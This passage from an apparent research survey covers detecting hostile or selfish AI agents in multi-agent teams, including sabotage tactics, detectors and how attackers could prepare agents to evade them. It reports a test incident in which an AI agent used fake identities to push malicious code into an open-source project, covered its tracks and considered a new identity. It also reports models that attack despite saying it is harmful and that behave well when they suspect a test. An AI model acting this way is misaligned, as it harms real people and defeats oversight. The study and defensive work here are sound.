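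If 5 per cent of coders are adversarial, and every adversary does the small job as reliably as a cooperative coder before sabotaging the large one, then good work on the small job has a likelihood ratio of 1. After seeing that work, the observer should still put the chance that the coder is adversarial at 5 per cent, so it will hand over the large job on the base rate alone.

If 15 per cent of coders are adversarial, the stable outcome is for an adversary to do the small job well about 63 per cent of the time. Good work then lowers the observer's suspicion from 15 to 10 per cent, and the observer hands over the large job one time in ten. If every adversary did the small job well, suspicion would stay at 15 per cent and the observer would refuse them the large job, so they would have nothing to wait for. Nor would it be stable for all of them to sabotage the small job, because good work would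 then prove that a coder was cooperative, and an adversary would gain by doing it well.

The prospect of future work gives an uncooperative coder a lasting reason to do the current job properly, because it wants the fees from later ones. An adversary values later jobs mainly as chances to do more damage, so the same prospect only leads it to postpone the sabotage. The reputation scores covered earlier don't show which of these reasons is behind an agent's good work.

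### Signals that cost an adversary more

A cooperative coder could try to prove itself, but an adversary can copy any proof that is cheap enough. The economist Michael Spence set out the general condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A signal separates two types if it is worth sending for one and not for the other. If c is the cost of the signal and B the benefit of being trusted, then

c(cooperative) < B(cooperative) and c(adversarial) > B(adversarial).

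Suppose a coder must pay a deposit, which it loses if anyone finds a serious flaw in its work within a year. Assume that 2 per cent of cooperative coders and 60 per cent of adversarial ones lose the deposit, and that the job is worth $100 to a cooperative coder and $500 to an adversary. A deposit of D has an expected cost of 0.02D to the cooperative coder, so it will pay up to $5,000. The adversary's expected cost is 0.6D, so it will stay away if the deposit is above $833. A deposit between these amounts therefore deters the adversary but not the cooperative coder.

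The deposit can fail in several ways. A weak but honest coder with a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw won't pay more than $1,000, so a higher deposit would exclude it. If a rival company would pay the adversary $20,000 for the sabotage, only a deposit above $33,333 would deter it, and no cooperative coder would pay that much. The required deposit is also too high for cooperative coders when flaws are hard to find. If planted flaws are found only 6 per cent of the time, it has to exceed $8,333.

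A coder can signal cooperation without putting up money by accepting narrower permissions, letting the observer rerun its tests, or opening its logs. These measures barely hinder a cooperative coder but take away an adversary's opportunities to do harm. A language-model agent can produce a friendly tone, a detailed explanation, or a promise of good faith just as easily whatever its aim, so these don't help the observer tell a cooperative agent from a hostile one.

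### Sabotage that passes for help

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, measured how much damage an agent can do while it appears to cooperate. They planted one hostile agent at a random position in teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The defender sees only the task description and what the agents write, so it can't check their instructions. The hostile agent follows one of four strategies:

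- pushing inferior solutions: it argues for a defensible but worse option because it is "safer" or "simpler"
- reframing the task: it shifts the discussion little by little towards a related question that nobody asked
- false facts: it presents something invented as common knowledge, such as a programming library that doesn't exist
- delay: it raises side issues and insists on more checks

Teams of equals that discussed and voted lost the most in open-ended work. Their success rate on coding problems fell from 84 per cent to 55 with false facts and 51 with reframing. Their accuracy on short biographies fell from 70 per cent to 45 with false facts. Teams in which a senior agent divided the work and another checked it lost less on coding, falling from 76 per cent to 66 with false facts and 62 with reframing. Accuracy under reframing also fell as Xie and colleagues added agents or rounds of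 discussion.

Their detector, AgentXposed, builds on HEXACO, a model of human personality with six traits, one of which is honesty-humility.

1. **Profile.** A language model reads an agent's role and early messages, and scores the agent from 1 to 10 on each trait.
2. **Monitor.** It updates the scores as the agent writes more. If the average change across the traits exceeds 1 point, the detector starts asking questions.
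3. **Question.** It writes questions for each agent and adapts them to the answers. They follow the Reid technique, a police interrogation method, and are meant to reveal contradictions without an open accusation.
4. **Decide.** It identifies hostile agents by how far their scores have moved from the first profile.

If an agent's honesty score drops from 7 to 4, its conscientiousness score drops from 8 to 5, and its other four scores stay the same, the average change is (3 + 3)/6 = 1, just too small to trigger questions.

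The next table covers teams of equals answering multiple-choice questions. Without a hostile agent, the teams got 85 per cent right and used about 6,500 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per question.

| Hidden strategy | Correct answers (%) | Tokens per question | Hostile agents caught (%) | Flags that were right (%) | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferior solutions | 73 | 7,664 | 73.8 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
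| False facts | 76 | 6,971 | 67.5 | 78.3 | 72.5 |
| Reframing | 79 | 7,279 | 66.3 | 77.9 | 71.6 |
| Delay | 83 | 10,941 | 56.3 | 76.3 | 64.8 |

Strategies that hurt accuracy less were harder to detect, as would be expected when sabotage is rare. The delay strategy hardly changed the answers but raised token use by 68 per cent, which harms an owner who pays by the token. AgentXposed reached an F1 score above 89 against undisguised attacks in centrally coordinated teams. For teams of equals, the paper's text reports scores above 71 for all four hidden strategies, but its table gives 64.75 for delay.

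AgentXposed checks whether an agent changes from its first profile, but the hostile agent in these tests received its instructions before the discussion began. If it is already pretending to cooperate in its first messages, the first profile describes that pretense, and the agent shows no change as long as it keeps pretending. Every run also contained exactly one hostile agent, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in a population where such agents are rare.

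### Questioning an agent that expects questions

AgentXposed's results come from agents with no reported preparation for its questions. An attacker could easily add a line to the hostile agent's instructions telling it to answer as a modest, conscientious colleague throughout. Psychologists have linked low honesty-humility to deceptive behaviour in people, but a language model can adopt a personality on request. Good answers from an agent prepared this way are therefore hardly any evidence that it is cooperative.

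Personality questions may still catch careless attackers. For example, a compromised agent may repeat the planted instructions when asked why it changed its position. But the method would become less useful as attackers learned about it.

Questions about the work itself are harder for a hostile agent to prepare for. The observer could ask the coder which inputs make its function fail, then test inputs the coder didn't name. A saboteur has to disclose the flaw or give an answer that a test can prove wrong. A wrong answer doesn't show that the coder is hostile, since a weak coder may not know about the flaw, but the observer finds the flaw either way.

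### What hidden-role games show

In games such as Werewolf (also called Mafia) and Avalon, a few players secretly work against the rest. These few know each other, while the others have to work out who they are. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) gave the first rigorous definition of the best play in these games, called a hidden-role equilibrium. The cooperative team chooses its strategy first, and the adversaries, who know that strategy, respond in the most damaging way they can. The equilibrium is the team strategy with the best expected result against that response.

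The order in which the two sides commit to their strategies matters. If the adversaries had to commit first, the cooperative players could agree on a password that the adversaries didn't know and use it to identify one another in the first round. An observer of software agents should make the same pessimistic assumption that attackers already know its methods, because they can often read about them.

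Imitating a cooperative agent also limits what an adversary can say. In the analysis by Carminati and colleagues, a hostile player may send only messages that some cooperative player could have sent, because any other message would give it away. If the observer asks the planner, coder and tester, each in private, which files changed, a lying coder has to give an answer that an honest coder might have given and that fits the other two reports.

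The strategy is easiest to compute when the team has a trusted mediator. Every cooperative player reports honestly to the mediator, which recommends an action to everyone without necessarily knowing who is hostile. If more than half the players are honest and can talk in private, they can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol. If the number of players is also fixed and the hostile minority acts as one, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the game. Most other cases are at least NP-hard or coNP-hard, so no efficient general method is known for them. Carminati and colleagues computed exact solutions for complete five- and six-player versions of Avalon.

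Such a strategy maximises the team's expected result without necessarily identifying the adversaries, because a team can do well by choosing actions that limit the damage no matter which agents are hostile. However, the analysis assumes two sides with exactly opposite interests, so it doesn't cover a selfish coder who wants the project to succeed at someone else's expense.

Agents can also learn these games by trial and error. Kopparapu and colleagues built *Hidden Agenda* (2022), a two-team game in a simple two-dimensional world, where agents learned to form partnerships and vote on suspects without using natural language. *Classifying ambiguous identities in hidden-role Stochastic games with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses Red-10, a card game in which players don't know at first who their teammates are. One neural network estimates the probability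 that another player is a teammate, and a second estimates the danger of getting this wrong. The agent cooperates if the first estimate is higher.

In the initial training, Han and colleagues set the danger to the share of the round that has passed. So an agent that is 60 per cent sure of a teammate would cooperate with it halfway through the round, but not once 70 per cent of it has passed. This fits Kreps and Wilson's finding that imitation tends to break down near the end. The first network identified teammates about as well as top human players. In a software project, though, the riskiest step may come early, so the danger should depend on what the next job could damage.

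### Lying and spotting lies in Werewolf

Early tests suggested that language models were better at deceiving than at noticing deception. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several of these tests, including one in which GPT-4 impostors lied convincingly and the other players were poor at detecting them.

More recent results suggest that skill at deceiving others and skill at detecting deception often go together. *Game Arena* (2026) rates models separately for each role in Werewolf, so that luck in role assignment doesn't distort the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did well both as werewolves and on the villagers' side, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. In *WereWolf-Plus* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was best both at identifying which side others were on and at playing the werewolf. Other models tended to identify players less accurately when they faced it. An observer's accuracy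 against weak deceivers is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy against strong ones.

A model's results against other models may also overstate its skill. *Beyond Survival* (2025) compared models' statements and votes with the strategies of winning human teams, using more than 100 hours of recorded games. Roughly half the models scored below 0.50, with clear gaps in deception and counterfactual reasoning. Newer models may well do better.

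A hostile agent may sound only slightly different from a cooperative one. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers in 150 Chinese Werewolf games between 12 models. After adjustment for model and length, the werewolves' statements scored higher for both certainty and uncertainty. The largest difference was in emotional emphasis, and it depended on a single intensifying word. Its effect size was 0.145, which means a randomly chosen werewolf statement was more emphatic than a randomly chosen villager statement about 57 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

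Five language models that judged the statements were right 60.8 to 70.2 per cent of the time. If a judge is equally accurate for both roles, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 to 2.4, so one verdict would raise a 5 per cent suspicion that an agent is hostile to 11 per cent at most. Cui and colleagues also warn that these are differences between roles, because nobody checked which statements were lies. Werewolves have different information and goals from villagers, so their statements could differ even when they are not lying, just as a coder's and a tester's would.

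### Peers that vouch for one another

Adversaries can also work together. Yang and colleagues give the example of two compromised agents that exchange hidden messages in ordinary traffic and then both tell the group that something looks harmless. Because the two are coordinating, the observer can't count their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

Even the possibility of collusion takes away most of the value of extra approvals. Suppose an honest reviewer approves 95 per cent of the sound code that cooperative coders submit and 10 per cent of the flawed code that adversarial coders submit. The observer starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the coder is adversarial. In the second row, there is a 30 per cent chance that an adversarial coder's reviewers are all its allies and approve everything.

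| Suspicion of the coder after | One approval | Three approvals | Ten approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers always independent | 0.55% | 0.006% | Practically 0 |
| 30% chance that an adversary's reviewers are allies | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

If the reviewers may be colluding with the coder, a second and third approval add very little reason to trust the coder, and ten approvals are slightly less reassuring than one. This is because ten honest reviewers would all approve sound code only about 60 per cent of the time, while ten colluding reviewers would always approve.

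To detect collusion, the observer has to look at how agents treat each other. The observer could send the tester the same flawed function twice, once under the coder's name and once under another. If the tester keeps passing flaws only when they carry the coder's name, the two may be working together, although the tester may also trust a colleague with a good record. Picking reviewers at random from different owners also helps, because a hostile coder then can't choose its own. If one peer turns out to be hostile, the observer should recheck everything that peer approved.

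### Fake accounts in a real software project

In July 2026, an AI agent invented its own allies during a cybersecurity challenge run on a simulated network by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

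In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the whole attempt took 34 hours.

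The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The fake supporters failed because people examined the code itself. One member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Agents can therefore work together without ever exchanging a private message, and a monitor that watches only the team's own channels would miss it.

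Mythos 5 could be classed as either uncooperative or adversarial. It was harming the project as a means of completing its assigned challenge, as an uncooperative agent might. To the maintainer, however, it was a contributor that deliberately tried to corrupt the shared code.

### What the agent says and what it does

AISI later replayed the incident with simulated tools (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the agent carry on or asked it about the situation. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to carry on, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers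 also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. These results are a serious problem for detectors such as AgentXposed, because an agent may give the right answers without preparing for the questions and still do the opposite.

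Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't always reveal that it is hostile. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, since the invalid arguments always favoured continuing the attack. A monitor that reads such reasoning may therefore see an agent that appears to believe it is doing nothing wrong.

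### When an agent suspects a test

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often the models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery (%) | Main reason stated for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical barriers |
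| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical barriers |

A model with a low attack rate may still be unsafe to work with. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave differently where attacking is easier. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on creating an account partly because of a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Making identities harder to create seems to stop some attacks.

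The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it may act differently when it believes they are real.

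A model that recognises tests can look much safer than it is. Suppose it attacks in 60 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, it will attack in only 3 per cent of them, a twentyfold drop with no change in its behaviour elsewhere. To get down to 0.3 per cent, as Mythos 5.1 did, it would have to recognise 99.5 per cent of tests. Such reliable recognition seems unlikely, so better alignment probably accounts for part of the drop.

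A special trial job for the coder has the same weakness as the warm-up questions that attackers gamed in the trust-score tests. Random checks on real jobs avoid this weakness, but the observer finds the sabotage only after it has happened and may have to withdraw code already in use.

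## How identification methods are tested and what the scores show

Researchers test an identification method by running it on agents whose true labels they know, usually because they planted the attackers. They count how many hostile agents the method flags or misses, and how many cooperative agents it flags or does not flag. Most published scores are calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
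| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | The share of hostile agents that the detector flags | Cooperative agents that it also flags |
| False-positive rate | The share of cooperative agents that it flags | Hostile agents that it misses |
| Precision (P) | The share of flagged agents that are hostile | Hostile agents that it misses |
| F1 score | The harmonic mean of precision and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R) | Cooperative agents that it rightly leaves alone |
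| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities are right, so that 70% of agents rated 70% likely to be hostile really are | Whether the detector can tell agents apart |
| Time to detection | The number of steps between the first harmful act and the flag | How much damage each step does |
| Harm before detection | The damage up to the flag | The damage that wrong flags do |

A detector can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless add-on packages for agents. On packages from sources outside its training data, one detector caught 95.6 per cent of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At the benchmark's overall mix of malicious and harmless packages, these rates give an F1 score of 0.89, compared with the 0.87 that a detector would get by flagging every package.

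A detector's low false-positive rate may hold only for the type of material used to measure it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports new tests of detectors that look for planted instructions. One detector, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, but 30.1 per cent of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 66.9 per cent on another.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what researchers count. On the first benchmark, ProtectAI v2's false alarms would have stopped 69.1 per cent of tasks, because a task can use several tools and one false alarm is enough to stop it. Similarly, if a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of messages and its mistakes are independent, a cooperative coder that sends 20 messages has a 33 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

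Calibration helps an observer combine a verdict with other evidence, but it isn't enough. An observer that assigns every peer the base rate as its probability of being uncooperative is perfectly calibrated, yet it can't tell cooperative peers from uncooperative ones.

*StepShield* (2026) adds a measure of timing, the early intervention rate, which measures how often a detector identifies a harmful step within three steps of the agent's departure from its task. The paper contrasts early detection, which has a rate of 0.89, with late detection, at 0.23, a gap that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. A flag raised before the agent has done anything wrong counts as a false alarm.

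Average detection times can mislead if they cover only the agents a detector caught. Suppose one detector catches all ten saboteurs, each after 10 harmful steps. Another catches the five most careless after 3 harmful steps each and misses the other five, which take 40 each. The second detector has the better average detection time, 3 steps rather than 10, but it allows 215 harmful steps in total, compared with 100 for the first.

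Wrongly flagging an agent can lead to damage that a false-positive rate doesn't measure, because the rate counts each false accusation as one error, however much damage the accused agent then causes. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how to build tests in which someone falsely accuses an agent of causing a fault, and the agent can't access the evidence that would clear it. The tests record whether the agent accepts the blame and changes correct work, then replay later events to see what breaks.

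### How the base rate changes the result

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of hostile agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The table shows what happens when it checks 1,000 agents.

| Share of agents that are hostile | Hostile agents flagged | Other agents flagged | Precision | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 0.77 |
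| 37.5% (three in eight) | 338 | 31 | 92% | 0.91 |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 1 per cent, most of the agents it flags are cooperative, because cooperative agents outnumber the others 99 to 1.

The last row matches SentinelNet's tests, in which three of the eight agents in every team were hostile. Attacks make up an even larger share of other benchmarks. According to *CASPIAN* (2026), which uses two of them, TAMAS has 300 adversarial scenarios and 100 benign ones, and ACIArena contributes 258 and 69. An F1 score from such a test is a poor guide to performance in a population with few attackers. For example, AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.93 in teams that didn't work in rounds, but the same recall and false-positive rate would give about 0.24 if 1 per cent of agents were hostile.

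The probabilities a detector reports also depend on how common hostile agents were in the teams it was calibrated on. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on teams in which three of eight agents are hostile, and it gives the coder a 90 per cent probability of being hostile. The evidence has raised the odds from 3:5 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 15. In a population where 1 per cent of agents are hostile, the same evidence would give a probability of only 13 per cent.

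Nobody knows the real base rate for agents on an open network. If researchers report recall and the false-positive rate separately, readers can work out the precision for whatever base rate they think likely.

At low base rates, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, which takes many attack-free runs to measure. The test of *AgentShield* (2026), a detector for single agents, is a good model. It ran 97 ordinary tasks five times each without attacks and reported the false-positive rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval. By the formula used for that interval, even a detector with no false alarms in 485 runs could have a true rate of up to 0.8 per cent. If repeating a task adds no new information, only the 97 tasks count, and the upper limit rises to 3.8 per cent. With 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent base rate, about half of all flags are correct at a false-positive rate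 of 0.8 per cent, and about a fifth are correct at 3.8 per cent.

### What 44 evaluations measured

In their September 2026 review, Yang and colleagues audit 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Forty-two keep the set of agents fixed, and the other two let a system start a limited number of new agents under one administrator. Ten use deception games or negotiation. Only 18 report exactly how many agents took part, which readers need to know to calculate what share was hostile.

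Thirteen of the works compute an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same thing. Suppose researchers run ten teams, each with one attacker and four honest agents, and in six teams the attacker persuades exactly one honest agent of a false answer. The success rate is 60 per cent if the researchers count teams in which anyone was persuaded, 15 per cent if they count honest agents who were persuaded, and zero if they count teams whose majority changed its answer. Yang and colleagues want researchers to put the unit in the name, as in "per-run" or "per-message" success rate, and to define what counts as success.

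They also want tests to show what interaction contributes to a failure. They distinguish four cases:

- The failure is just as likely when the agent works alone.
- Interaction makes the failure more likely or more harmful.
- The failure appears only when agents or steps combine, as when harmless-looking pieces of a request add up to a harmful one.
- The failure can't exist without several agents, as with collusion.

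To tell the first two cases apart, researchers need to run the same attack on a single agent. Suppose a poisoned web page leads a team to release unsafe code in 45 per cent of runs. If a coder working alone writes the same unsafe code in 40 per cent of runs, teamwork adds only 5 percentage points. Of the 21 works that study such failures, six make this comparison. Collusion has no single-agent version, so researchers should keep the team and change how its members are related, for example by cutting the link between the coder and the tester. Of the 36 works where this test is appropriate, twelve use it.

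Detectors need a similar check, because a method that seems to learn from a team's interactions may get most of its accuracy from something simpler. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against a simpler version that has no trained network and only compares the text vectors of the agents' messages. Averaged over four team layouts, the trained network raised AUC from 70 to 79 per cent for planted instructions, but only from 73 to 75 per cent for false memories. They call the simpler version consistently inferior, although it did slightly better against planted instructions in randomly connected teams.

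### Gaps in the tests

Many tests include an attacker in every run, so they can't show what a detector does when there is none. Miao and colleagues did run BlindGuard without an attack, and the teams' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy with no defence. But accuracy is a poor check on false alarms, because a team may still answer correctly after losing honest agents. If BlindGuard still cut off its three highest-scoring agents, it excluded three honest agents in every run, and the others could answer the questions without them. Xu and colleagues varied the share of compromised agents from 0 to 40 per cent, but their main results are averages over these levels, so they don't show the runs with no compromised agents separately.

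Detectors also perform better when the number of attackers is known in advance. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) follows BlindGuard in always labelling the three highest-scoring agents as attackers. When Miao and colleagues replaced this rule with a fixed threshold, the success rate of memory attacks rose from 9 per cent to 15 per cent in randomly connected teams and to 16 per cent in teams with one central agent. The rate hardly changed in the other two layouts.

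Few tests include honest but incompetent agents that could be mistaken for adversaries, and some methods assume there are none. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) presents SecMAS, which picks the answer that agrees best with a large enough group of the others. Its security guarantee assumes that honest agents' answers are close to the correct one, and may fail otherwise. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) defines faulty and adversarial agents separately but treats them as indistinguishable to their teammates.

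Even a competent agent can look hostile if it works in an unusual way. Miao and colleagues report that BlindGuard tended to flag honest agents that used an unusual format or added their own assumptions, and to miss hostile agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts.

**Uncooperative agents.** Threat models often leave out self-interested agents. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), every agent that isn't malicious is honest and follows the rules. INFA-Guard, by Zhou and colleagues, classifies agents as benign, infected or attacking, with no class for self-interested ones. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) comes closer by separating benign, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious cases, but it doesn't classify an agent's peers.

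As with the memory attacks used to test INFA-Guard, the "adversarial" agent in the experiments by Abedini and colleagues is closer to a compromised one, because its instructions present the wrong answer as authoritative. Detecting this agent therefore shows only that a method can recognise an agent that persists in an error.

Some recent tests tell attackers about the defence so that they can adapt to it. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025), attackers received a description of the team's structure and the scoring method, and the monitor still identified malicious agents correctly in 81 to 82 per cent of cases. It also flagged honest agents that others had misled. The paper presents this as a benefit because it protects the team's answer, but in a test of identification these flags would be errors.

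Miao and colleagues gave their attacking agents the correct answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while defending a wrong answer. BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 76 and 84 per cent, about the same as before. However, they tested only one rewritten prompt, and a determined attacker could try hundreds against its own copy of the detector and use the one that worked best.

**Mixed models and newcomers.** Miao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested several language models, but used the same model for every agent in a team. Their results show whether a detector works with each model, but not whether it would flag an honest agent merely for running on a different model from its teammates. Tests with newcomers are even rarer. Nearly all the works in Yang and colleagues' audit fix the team's membership before the run begins, so they can't show how many of a newcomer's jobs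 an observer needs to see before its verdict is more accurate than a guess from the base rate.

### What simple games can show

Games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma avoid some of these problems because researchers control the payoffs and can easily tell cooperation from defection. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that behaviour in such games is weak evidence of how agents will behave in deployment, for four reasons:

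- The games are much simpler than real work. More complex scenarios are harder to interpret, because poor reasoning can look like a lack of cooperation.
- Language models respond to wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and they have probably seen the classic games in their training data.
- An agent may cooperate only because it is too weak a strategist to see how it could gain by defecting. A more capable agent might not.
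- Agents may recognise the game as a test, as several models did in the replays of the AISI incident.

The weak-strategist problem applies less to today's strongest models than to those available when the foundation made the argument, but more capable models can probably also recognise tests more easily.

The foundation suggests measuring specific properties of agents across many different tasks, and separately studying how each property affects interactions between agents. Two of the properties it lists matter directly for identification. One is whether an agent can judge how trustworthy others are, which is the skill an observer needs. The other is whether an agent dislikes others benefiting, which would distinguish a spiteful peer from a merely selfish one. The foundation still considers simulated scenarios useful for testing whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

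In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue for using simple games as controlled tests. In an open-ended environment, many things change at once, so it is hard to tell why an agent failed. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers can more easily see whether an agent misjudged its opponent, communicated badly or chose the wrong action. They can also change one thing at a time, as Huynh and colleagues did when they scaled all the payoffs and changed nothing else.

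M3-BENCH has 24 games and scores an agent's actions, stated reasoning and messages separately. This can reveal an agent that cooperates while writing that it plans to exploit its partner later, which a score based only on outcomes would not show. The three scores can differ widely. In a simplified form of poker, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 85 out of 100 for its actions, 94 for its reasoning and 50 for its messages. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that stated reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision.

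These two positions are compatible. If an observer can't distinguish selfish from hostile players in a game with known payoffs, there is little reason to trust it to do so in a software project. An observer that succeeds in the game still needs to pass a more realistic test.

### A test of three-way identification

No test described here checks whether an observer can tell cooperative, uncooperative and adversarial peers apart. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) propose experiments that change an agent's situation to separate the possible motives behind its cooperative behaviour. The same approach could help separate the motives behind harmful behaviour.

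Researchers could use small software jobs like the login task, with hidden checks to test whether the finished code is safe. The observer would work with four peers at a time without knowing how many were hostile.

1. **Create the peers.** A cooperative peer earns points when the finished code passes the hidden checks. An uncooperative peer earns its fee minus its computing costs. An adversarial peer earns points when a flaw survives into the released code. Some cooperative peers run on a weak model, to serve as honest decoys.
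2. **Separate aim from appearance.** Each kind of peer gets instructions in many different wordings and runs on several models, including weak ones. Otherwise, the observer might learn to recognise a phrase or a model.
3. **Check that the aims work.** Before the main test, researchers confirm that the peers respond to their payoffs. An "uncooperative" agent that never takes a profitable shortcut would have the wrong label.
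4. **Vary the teams.** Half the teams have no adversary, and the rest have one or two. Halfway through, a newcomer replaces one peer.
5. **Change the incentives.** In some jobs, careless work saves the peer money. In others, it costs the peer its fee. In a third group it also costs the fee, and a tool points out every flaw before the peer hands in the code.
6. **Ask for verdicts.** After each job, the observer gives a probability for each of the three labels.

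*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) suggests a way to vary the uncooperative peers, by letting them share all, some or none of their teammates' goals. An agent that shares none isn't necessarily hostile, because it may not care whether the others succeed.

The changes in incentives provide most of the evidence for telling the kinds of peer apart. The next table gives invented figures for how often each kind might hand in work with a harmful flaw.

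| Peer | Carelessness saves money | Carelessness costs the fee | It costs the fee, and a tool points out flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative, strong | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Cooperative, weak | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Uncooperative | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 40% | 35% |

When carelessness saves money, the observer can't use a flaw to tell an uncooperative peer from an adversarial one. When carelessness loses the peer its fee, an adversarial peer is eight times as likely as an uncooperative one to produce a flaw, but only twice as likely as a weak one. Adding the tool raises the ratio of adversarial to weak to about nine, because a weak but willing peer will fix a flaw once it knows about it. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for all four kinds of peer, a single flaw raises the probability that the peer is adversarial to 41 per cent when carelessness saves money,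 60 per cent when it loses the fee, and 80 per cent when the tool is added.

A patient adversary would notice the changes and behave well whenever causing harm would put it at a large disadvantage. The experiment should therefore include adversaries that know the design and can practise against a copy of the observer. Researchers should also report results separately for adversaries that did no harm during the test, since the observer had nothing to detect.

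The labels should come from the peers' payoffs, because written definitions of conduct don't always separate selfish aims from adversarial ones. *Fig* (2026), a study of how agents behave in games, defines sabotage as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective. Both an adversary and a selfish agent that blocks a rival for its own gain fit that definition.

A two-way score, which measures only whether the observer can tell cooperative peers from the rest, would hide the errors this test is meant to find, such as mistaking uncooperative peers for adversarial ones. Suppose there are 100 peers with each label, and an observer recognises 95 of the cooperative ones but calls all the uncooperative and adversarial ones "adversarial". It would be right 98 per cent of the time about whether a peer is cooperative, but only 65 per cent of the time about which of the three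 labels applies. Researchers should therefore report how often the observer confuses each pair of labels.

Researchers could measure harm by regret, as *Colosseum* (2026) does for collusion. Regret is how far the result falls short of the best the team could have achieved by cooperating. It would include the damage done before the observing agent acted and the work lost if that agent excluded a good peer. *Colosseum* also reports that some agents planned in their messages to collude but often didn't carry out the plan, so researchers should check what peers do as well as what they write.

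To isolate the effect of interaction, each peer would also do the same jobs alone, and in some teams the coder and the tester would have no direct link. If the observer does equally well without seeing the peers interact, it is judging their individual work.

At a base rate of 1 per cent, a detector with 90 per cent recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would require testing about 3,800 cooperative peers, even if the detector wrongly flagged none of them.

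## Acting on a verdict that may be wrong

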